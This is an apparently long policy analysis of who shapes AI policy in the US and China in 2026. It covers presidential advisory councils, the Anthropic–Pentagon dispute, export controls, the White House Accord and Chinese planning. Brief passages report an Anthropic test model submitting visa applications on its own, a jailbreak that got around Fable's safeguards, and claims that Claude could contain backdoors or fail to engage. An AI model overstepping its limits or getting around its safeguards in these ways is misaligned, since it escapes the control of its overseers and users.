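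The order also criticised the scientific community, claiming that "ideological dogmas" threatened science by putting group identity above individual achievement, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. This may help explain why Trump was slow to appoint professors, but the order did not exclude them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) promised scientists and technologists from industry, academia and government. The order required expertise in education as well as technology, according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

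Critics object that these advisers will profit from their own advice. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said nearly all of them had a direct financial stake in the policies they would discuss. R&D World notes that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google is fighting federal competition cases. Critics had earlier made the same complaint about the security commission, whose chair, Schmidt, still held a large stake in Google's parent company. A privacy group had to go to court to make the commission open its records and meetings.

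Defenders of the appointments can reply, with good reason, that company leaders know the technology best. Companies build nearly all frontier models, and few professors have any experience of training one. If the president wants to know how quickly Nvidia can produce chips or what a new data centre needs, he should ask the people who do that work. A council of academics might give him disinterested advice based on old information.

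However, the argument doesn't fit Trump's choices very well. The first 13 included people from nuclear power and cryptocurrency, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but Taylor points out that they usually chose chief technology officers and heads of research. These appointees probably know more about how a model works than a chief executive does, and they have somewhat less to gain from a change in regulation. A president could get companies' knowledge by appointing their scientists and balance the companies' interests by appointing independent experts. Choosing chief executives makes more sense if the president also wants their investment or cooperation.

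Company leaders did not need the council to influence policy. By December 2025, three months before he joined PCAST, Huang had helped to persuade Trump to reverse a ban on selling AI chips to China, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). He had an obvious interest in the decision, since Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from customers with headquarters in China in the quarter to July 2026. We cannot know whether Trump would have reversed the ban without him. Also in December 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies met Kratsios and the energy secretary to discuss the Genesis Mission, according to Long's *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (2025).

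Trump's second PCAST had no ordinary members for its first 14 months. In that time, the administration reversed the chip ban and launched the Genesis Mission. Any advice that shaped those decisions came from outside the council. Two dozen House Democrats eventually wrote to ask what had happened to it.

Deborah Stine, who worked for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) under President Obama, told *Science* that PCASTs usually reflect the priorities of the president who appoints them. If she is right, the council's membership tells us more about what a president already wants than about what will change his mind. The members may also have less influence than they appear to. According to *Scientific American*, subcommittees do most of the council's work, and staff at a federally funded research centre in Washington largely prepare its reports.

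### Dismissals across the government

PCAST is the most prominent example of a wider change. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the administration has dismissed hundreds of volunteer experts from federal advisory roles since Trump returned to office. The Department of Homeland Security ended all its advisory committee memberships in January 2025, saying it wanted to stop misusing resources and put national security first. Li and the chief executives lost their seats on its AI board as a result. The Department of Energy later replaced six scientific committees, including one on advanced computing, with a single smaller one.

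Agencies have defended some of the replacements on scientific grounds. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, said its reconstituted Science Advisory Board, with a chair and 36 members, would provide "rigorous, independent, evidence-based, scientific advice". That may be true of some boards but not others, and the only way to tell is to look at who joined and what they recommended.

Most of the dismissed advisers probably had little to do with AI, so their departure explains little about current AI policy. It may matter more later, when agencies that want to know how AI affects medicine or air pollution will have fewer outside specialists who already understand how those agencies work. Trump has kept his science council, whereas Nixon abolished his, but replacing a committee's members can change the advice the government receives as much as abolishing the committee.

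### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after six AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Hindustan Times reports that its charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

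None of the four leaders is a research scientist. Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor came from Andreessen's venture capital firm. The charter lists two outside participants, Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Rice is a political scientist who became director of Stanford's Hoover Institution in 2020, so she is arguably an academic expert, but on foreign policy rather than on how AI systems work.

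The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to report. The report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Another question in the charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

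The members divided much of the work among themselves. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement. The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. They already faced a case in which an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

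The White House's account of the meeting, as reported by NDTV, listed the groups the force would consult: AI companies, consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, industry, and federal and state law enforcement agencies. Trump's announcement had also mentioned public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Neither list named universities or scientific bodies.

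The force may still hear from scientists. "Public interest groups" could include a scientific society, and officials can consult researchers inside the government, such as the testers at CAISSI, as CAISI is now called. But the lists suggest that nobody drafting them thought the force would need universities' agreement. University researchers who want to be heard will have to find another route, perhaps through an agency or a civil liberties group.

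### The risk report

The main formal route for scientific advice is a report on AI risk that the White House's AI task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) at its first meeting. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic includes the problem that worries many AI researchers most, so officials have not limited the study to comfortable subjects.

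Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study. A month earlier, Sacks had suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown, and said "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A sceptic can run a fair study, particularly if professional researchers do most of the drafting. But Sacks will co-chair the council that writes the report and also take part in the force that receives it. If the report finds little reason to worry, outsiders will struggle to tell whether that conclusion came from the evidence or from his existing opinion.

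The White House confirmed in early November that Trump had commissioned the report, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). There was no sign that PCAST had published it by 4 December.

Meanwhile, the force has started making practical arrangements. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November the force's members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and ways to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose AI-powered attacks. On 3 December, officials and the six companies that had signed the Accord agreed on dates for internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some of the deadlines fall on 31 December, six weeks before the force's report is due. If PCAST later recommends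 the same controls, it will have had little influence over them.

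## Do governments or AI companies decide what gets built?

American AI companies still choose which models to build, but the federal government has a growing say over who may use them and when. In early 2026 it tried to shut Anthropic out of federal work because the company would not allow two military uses of its models. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, then relented about two weeks later. Academic experts had very little to do with either episode.

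### What each side can withhold

A company can withhold its models, the staff who can build them, its computing power and its investors' money. The government can withhold contracts, export licences, building permits and secret information, and it can sometimes compel a company by law. Withholding something gives more leverage in a negotiation when the other side can't easily find a substitute.

A single contract is worth little to a leading AI company. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, about 2 per cent of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The government has more power when it can affect a company's business with other customers. Anthropic presented evidence that the measures against it would cost it at least half its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.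 The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this evidence as unrebutted.

Competition weakens each AI company's position with governments. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Cloud companies have leverage too, because AI companies train and sell their models on machines rented from them. The Cairo Review suggests cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators", able to warn about a model they host.

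### How states try to control private experts

*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) explains why states struggle to control technology that private experts develop. A state wants highly competent experts, but the most competent ones are the hardest to control. If it binds them with strict rules or replaces them with its own staff, it loses some of the skill it wanted.

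Two pressures affect how a state handles this trade-off. Rapid technological change makes officials depend on companies, so they tend to leave them alone. Competition with rival states makes officials want to take command. The article appeared before the events of 2026, but its four forms of control fit them fairly well:

| Form of control | How it works | When it is likely | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
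| Collaborative capacity-building | State and companies pool their resources | Both pressures are moderate | The Genesis Mission |
| Soft regulation | Voluntary guidelines with little or no enforcement | Technological change matters more | The White House Accord |
| Centralised capacity-building | The state builds its own expertise so that it can do without companies | Rivalry matters more | None for frontier models |
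| Hard regulation | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties | Both pressures are strong | The "all lawful uses" demand and the export controls on Anthropic |

Johansen and Kruck find that American policy on autonomous weapons has moved through all four forms in this order over recent decades. They expect officials to keep changing course because every form gives them too little competence or too little control. The government's use of three forms in a single year supports this, but it also makes the theory hard to test, since almost any policy would fit one of the four.

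The experts in this theory work for companies, and professors have little role in it. If officials believe companies have the expertise they need, they have little reason to bargain with universities.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, began as a contract negotiation. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

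In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He said that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

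The objection about weapons was a technical judgement, which might not apply to a better future model. The objection about surveillance was partly a view about what the law should allow, and an AI company has no special authority on that question. Oppenheimer's committee mixed technical and political advice in much the same way in 1949, and the military objected then too.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the immediate disagreement was about who should decide which uses to allow. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department's position. He argues that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but that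 it creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier, which seems close to declining its business.

### The government's response

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency production law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was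 a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had already started removing Claude.

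Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain backdoors, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. But two days later he told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that "we are very close here".

The government produced no evidence for the most alarming of these claims. Once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, see what users ask it or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before approving it.

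### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures before her. In her final ruling of 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The law she considered concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert military systems, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She granted a permanent injunction, but the department could still choose other suppliers and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

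The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

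The main legal difference was in the second law's wording. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that this did not require bad intent, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

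Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This worry is reasonable because Anthropic trains the next model, even though it cannot alter a deployed one, and tests may miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual conditions. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. AI's unpredictability is a reason to test every supplier's models, but it does not explain why only Anthropic should be excluded.

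Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from other contractors' products, so the department had some reason to go further. It is much harder to see why a company that makes boots for the Army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. According to National Law Review, the majority's definition might also cover an ordinary software supplier that can push updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that developers would be less willing to build in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

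On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 4 December. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott.

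Many outsiders tried to influence the judges. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, also filed one. None of the briefs before the September ruling came from a university or a scientific society, although the case depended partly on how AI models behave.

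Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but there is no sign that it changed the department's policy. By Dür's test, it had little influence over military AI, apart from denying the military one product. The government was worse off as well. By April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Officials still wanted Anthropic's competence after failing to control the company, as Johansen and Kruck would predict.

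### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The government temporarily placed Anthropic's models under export controls. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes both the company and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on the lifting of the controls. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) also reports it.

The controls covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. In mid-June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend use of both models by any foreign national. According to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*, this included people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which were American.

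The government said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users access to Mythos's abilities. Gold identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. The Cairo Review notes that the government gave no evidence or specifics, so outside researchers could not check who was right.

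On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. That sounds very much like licensing, which the administration had officially rejected.

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default".

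The controls show that the government can stop a finished model from reaching its users, at least briefly. They did not give the government a say in how Anthropic had designed or trained the model. But a company that expects officials to block a release may build something different next time, so the government could gradually gain influence over design too.

In the February dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, but in the June dispute they thought its safeguards were too weak. The government was therefore not consistently more or less cautious than the companies.

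### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Anthropic had lost to the administration in Washington four days earlier.

The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

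An outside auditor is not necessarily an independent expert. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies usually do for their accounts, an auditor may still do honest work but risks losing a client if it finds serious problems.

The companies avoided binding rules and kept their power to decide what to build. The administration got public promises without having to ask Congress for a law, and could then press the companies to set dates for keeping them, as it did on 3 December. The companies probably gained more, since breaking the promises carries no legal penalty. That could change if officials start treating compliance with the Accord as a condition for contracts or export approvals.

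No academic signed the Accord, and its reported terms don't reserve a role for academics. A company could hire university researchers to help with an audit, but it could just as well hire an accounting or security firm.

### Private companies with the state as a customer

When companies direct the research and the state buys the results, outside scientists are free to test released models, publish what they find and advise either side, but they are easy to ignore. They may also persuade a company's staff or customers, who have more leverage over it. The state influences the product through what it is willing to buy, though the $200 million agreement suggests that one military customer has limited influence.

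Companies also help decide what the military should want. On 30 September Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel to identify future military capabilities. Its co-leaders are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey (founder of the weapons company Anduril) and the former politician Newt Gingrich, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Watchdog groups have sued, arguing that the panel breaks federal rules on open meetings and balanced membership. In November a judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records but has not yet ruled on the main complaint.

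MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, has invited public submissions, but sending one in seems very unlikely to give a professor anything like the influence of a co-leader.

### Gradual control without ownership

The US government is already somewhat more than a customer of AI companies. The Cairo Review predicts that the country's AI industry will come to resemble its defence industry, in which companies are privately owned but depend on the state, work under security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis. This arrangement would avoid the legal disputes over compensation and intellectual property that a government takeover would cause.

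Four kinds of event could speed up the process:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in biology or cyber attacks.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or release.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
- A rival state makes a breakthrough.

Scientists could be useful here because somebody has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. During the Fable dispute, however, officials, Anthropic and Amazon seem to have handled that question among themselves. The Cairo Review describes the process as improvised and expects pressure for a more formal one. Formal rules could help outside scientists by requiring the government to consult independent experts or publish its evidence, but they could also shut those scientists out permanently by restricting the evidence to people with security clearances.

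Another weakness of gradual control is that nobody is clearly responsible. If a dangerous model reaches the public, the company that built it and the officials who approved it can blame each other. A scientist who wants to object may not know whom to persuade.

### One national project

In a single national project, the government would run the development of the most capable AI as one programme, either by taking over companies or by building its own laboratory. The Genesis Mission is not such a project, because it uses companies' frontier models. According to the Cairo Review, the United States is not close to formal nationalisation. It cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, but treats this as contingency planning.

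Supporters of a national project can make a reasonable case on safety. Competing companies have reason to cut corners, and a single project would have no domestic competitor. It could guard one set of model weights instead of several, and the government could pause the work with one order. Elected officials would also be responsible for decisions that company executives now make. Johansen and Kruck note that leaving private experts uncontrolled conflicts with democratic accountability for the use of force, and Hegseth made much the same complaint about "unelected tech executives".

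The argument that a national project would make AI safer depends on the government wanting to be careful. The government would still be racing other countries, which would probably treat the project as a military threat. A president who refused to put "brakes" on AI might speed the project up, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb.

A project would also have to keep the people who make the technology work. Johansen and Kruck expect a state to lose the most competence under centralised control, because it gives up the benefits of specialised private experts. Some researchers might refuse to work for the military, and others might leave if officials slowed them down. The project would also be expensive. Anthropic alone has been spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

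Perhaps the most serious danger of a national project is that it concentrates power. When several companies build AI, one company can refuse to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and still sell them to other customers. In a national project, the officials who wanted the surveillance would already control the model. An engineer who objected could resign, but would have no rival laboratory to join.

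Outside scientists' influence would depend almost entirely on how the government designed the project. It could create a statutory committee of them, like the one Oppenheimer chaired, with access to secret results and a right to advise the president. That would give a few academics more influence than they have now, since no AI company has to show unreleased models to a committee of professors. But the government could withdraw their clearances, as it withdrew Oppenheimer's, and everyone without a clearance would know only what officials chose to publish.

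Supporters could reduce this problem by giving committee members fixed terms, letting scientific bodies choose some of them, and requiring the project to send the members' objections to Congress. These protections would be easier to secure while Congress is still writing the law, as the physicists found in 1945–46.

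## How much say do scientists have in China's AI programme?

Chinese scientists' influence depends on reaching Communist Party leaders and the officials who draft plans, because they cannot lobby an independent legislature as American physicists did in 1945. In March 1986 four scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, urging him to invest in strategically important technologies. President Reagan's missile defence programme had alarmed Chinese space scientists, and China Daily's *programs origin began at symposium in hebei* describes an earlier meeting at which one of them, Ren Xinmin, warned that China would fall even further behind other space powers.

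Deng approved the proposal within two days, according to the encyclopedia entry *863 Program*, and the programme took its name from the year and month of the letter. The entry puts the initial fund at 10 billion yuan, or 5 per cent of government spending in 1986, which seems far too much for one year and was probably spread over many. The programme ran until 2016, funded research on intelligent computers and robots, and helped produce the Loongson processors and the Tianhe supercomputers.

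Access to Deng mattered so much because hardly anyone could overrule him. A ministry that disliked the idea might have delayed it for years, much as Briggs did when he locked the British bomb papers in his safe, but few officials would openly obstruct something Deng had approved. The four scientists also had unusual standing because they had all worked on China's nuclear weapons or satellites, and a younger professor with the same idea would probably have got no reply.

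By Dür's test, the letter probably affected when the programme started and what it covered, but it is less clear that China needed the letter to start such a programme at all. Deng already wanted to modernise Chinese science, and the scientists told him how to pursue that aim. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, presents the programme as a response to worldwide technological competition.

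### The 2017 plan

The 2017 AI plan also began with senior scientists, but it passed through many more hands. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that elects leading engineers and advises the government, started a study of AI strategy around the end of 2015. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University, led the work. In a 2016 article he argued that the field was entering a new stage, "AI 2.0", and proposed five directions for it:

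- learning from very large amounts of data
- combining the intelligence of many people online
- reasoning across text, images and sound
- joining human and machine intelligence
- building autonomous machines

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which included versions of all five. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* says the Ministry of Science and Technology was probably the plan's main author and certainly led its implementation.

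The ministry ran an office of 15 government departments to carry out the plan. In November 2017 it also set up an advisory committee under Pan and chose four companies to build national AI platforms: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Academics therefore kept a formal advisory role, while officials controlled the budget and companies had most of the data and engineers. The ministry's expert committees later wrote ethical principles, and Sheehan finds traces of their language in China's proposals for global AI governance.

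Pan's influence is easier to see in the plan's research topics than in the decision to have a plan. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with a long history in China, and that October the Obama administration published its own AI strategy. After these events, Chinese leaders would probably have wanted a plan by 2017 even without Pan. But they might have chosen quite different topics if Pan's group had not already prepared a list.

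### Lectures to the Politburo

Academics sometimes address the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen senior leaders, at its regular study sessions. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, lectured it on AI on 31 October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert at Xi'an Jiaotong University, did the same on 25 April 2025. Both belong to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Zheng had published a paper in 2017 on combining human and machine intelligence, one of Pan's five directions, so the leaders were hearing from the circle that had helped shape the plan.

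A study session shows that the leadership considers a subject important and trusts a particular expert to explain it. It also signals to lower officials what to take seriously. It can't show that the lecturer changed anyone's mind. Party offices choose the topic and speaker and review the lecture in advance, and state media report Xi Jinping's remarks at length but say little about the lecture.

Gao cannot have prompted the 2017 plan, because he spoke more than a year after it appeared. Zheng's influence is harder to judge. At Zheng's session, Xi called for self-reliance in chips and software, and for early-warning and emergency systems to deal with AI risks. Zheng may have suggested some of this, or officials may have chosen him because he agreed with what they had already written. Early drafts of the lecture and the speech might show which, but the Party does not publish them.

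### How scholars changed one regulation

Influence is easier to trace in China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which news or videos people see and which orders delivery riders get. For *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the regulation's text and spoke to advisers who had helped draft it.

The process began with a political worry. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said his popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The Party had always been able to hold an editor responsible for what the public read, and its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, soon rebuked him. More criticism and several punishments followed. In 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked an industry alliance to study the technology. The alliance formed a committee under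 a government think tank, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. It held workshops with academics and companies and drafted technical requirements.

Scholars outside this process then helped to widen the regulation. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying food-delivery riders, and in September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in a long article about riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. The article caused a huge public outcry, which state media joined. In July 2021 seven agencies told delivery companies to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The internet regulator put protections for workers' pay and rest into its own regulation, and advisers told Sheehan that it did so because of the article and the outcry.

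The Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms among the subjects that needed new rules. The regulator knew far more about censorship than about machine learning, so it needed outside help. Sheehan reports that officials may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. The draft then goes to the regulator's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public for comment and back to the ministries. Three other agencies also signed the final rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021.

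Academics contributed to some provisions much more than others:

| Provision | Where it came from | Academics' part |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms must promote content the Party approves of | The Party's dispute with Toutiao | Technical advice |
| Platforms must protect workers' pay and rest | Public anger about delivery riders | Supplied the research behind the article |
| Companies must register certain algorithms | A long Chinese tradition of registers, and possibly New York City's list of algorithms | A law professor, Liu Deliang, proposed a register in 2016 |
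| Companies must not use algorithms to create monopolies | Probably the market regulator | None known |

The sociologists probably did influence the workers' provision, since an internet censor has no obvious reason to think about riders' pay. But they needed a journalist to make their findings famous, and they benefited from Xi's existing campaign against inequality and the power of large companies. Officials accepted the scholars' account of the problem but did not let the workers organise to solve it, and police were detaining the leaders of delivery strikes. The delivery companies loosened some time limits, though anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remained gruelling.

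Sheehan also observes that these rules protect Chinese citizens from companies but not from the state. Scholars could add a new purpose to a regulation when it suited the Party, but nothing in this case suggests they could have restricted the government's use of algorithms.

### The draft laws

Legal scholars had less success when they tried to write a general AI law. The State Council put such a law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected China to draft one "in the years ahead". In August 2023 a group led by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law, which proposed a national AI office and a list of risky uses that would need a permit. Another group, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published a rival draft in March 2024.

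Neither draft became law. By 2025 the legislature's annual plan no longer included a separate AI law, and that October lawmakers instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. In September 2026, when the technology analyst Poe Zhao described China's binding rules for generative AI in The Indian Express (*Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*), he still cited the government's 2023 interim measures.

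Leaders probably lost interest in the law because they feared slowing the industry down. Sheehan writes that after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was, they reconsidered the balance between controlling technology companies and helping them grow. The scholars were free to propose a statute but could not get it passed, though their work may still influence later rules.

### Planners and private companies

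ChatGPT also strengthened the economic planners. According to Sheehan, the leadership asked the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy, although it never announced this. The science ministry has played a smaller part in domestic AI regulation since a 2023 reorganisation, but it now houses the office of a Party commission on science and technology, which gives it direct access to top leaders. Scientists who advise through the ministry may therefore reach more powerful people but have less say over detailed rules.

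According to The Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) includes government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and management of AI risks from development to use. Scientists can help design the model evaluations, but much of the plan is about spreading AI through the economy and bringing computing power under national coordination.

The models come mostly from private companies, as they do in America. Alibaba was one of the four companies the government chose in 2017, but DeepSeek was not founded until 2023, so officials did not plan its success. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a discussion of the government's annual report. The following month Xi met Liang and other entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's Jack Ma. Company founders now have some of the access to China's leaders that senior weapons scientists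 had in 1986.

Companies have some leverage because the state needs their engineers, but a company has to satisfy regulators before it releases a model to the public. The algorithm register began as a simple filing system, but officials later refused to accept a filing until they considered the model safe enough. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably consider harsher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted state guidance, for example on military uses. A Chinese company that publicly refused such a use would be taking a much bigger risk than Anthropic did when it refused.

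The government also limits experts' travel. American newspapers reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. American visa rules also make these visits harder. It is unclear how many researchers these limits affect, but scientists who need permission to travel have good reason not to embarrass the officials who grant it.

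### Who speaks for China on AI safety?

The clearest effect of Chinese scientists' foreign contacts may be the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of government AI safety institutes. Foreign specialists told Chinese ones that China needed its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Sheehan reports that some leading Chinese experts then pressed the government to create one.

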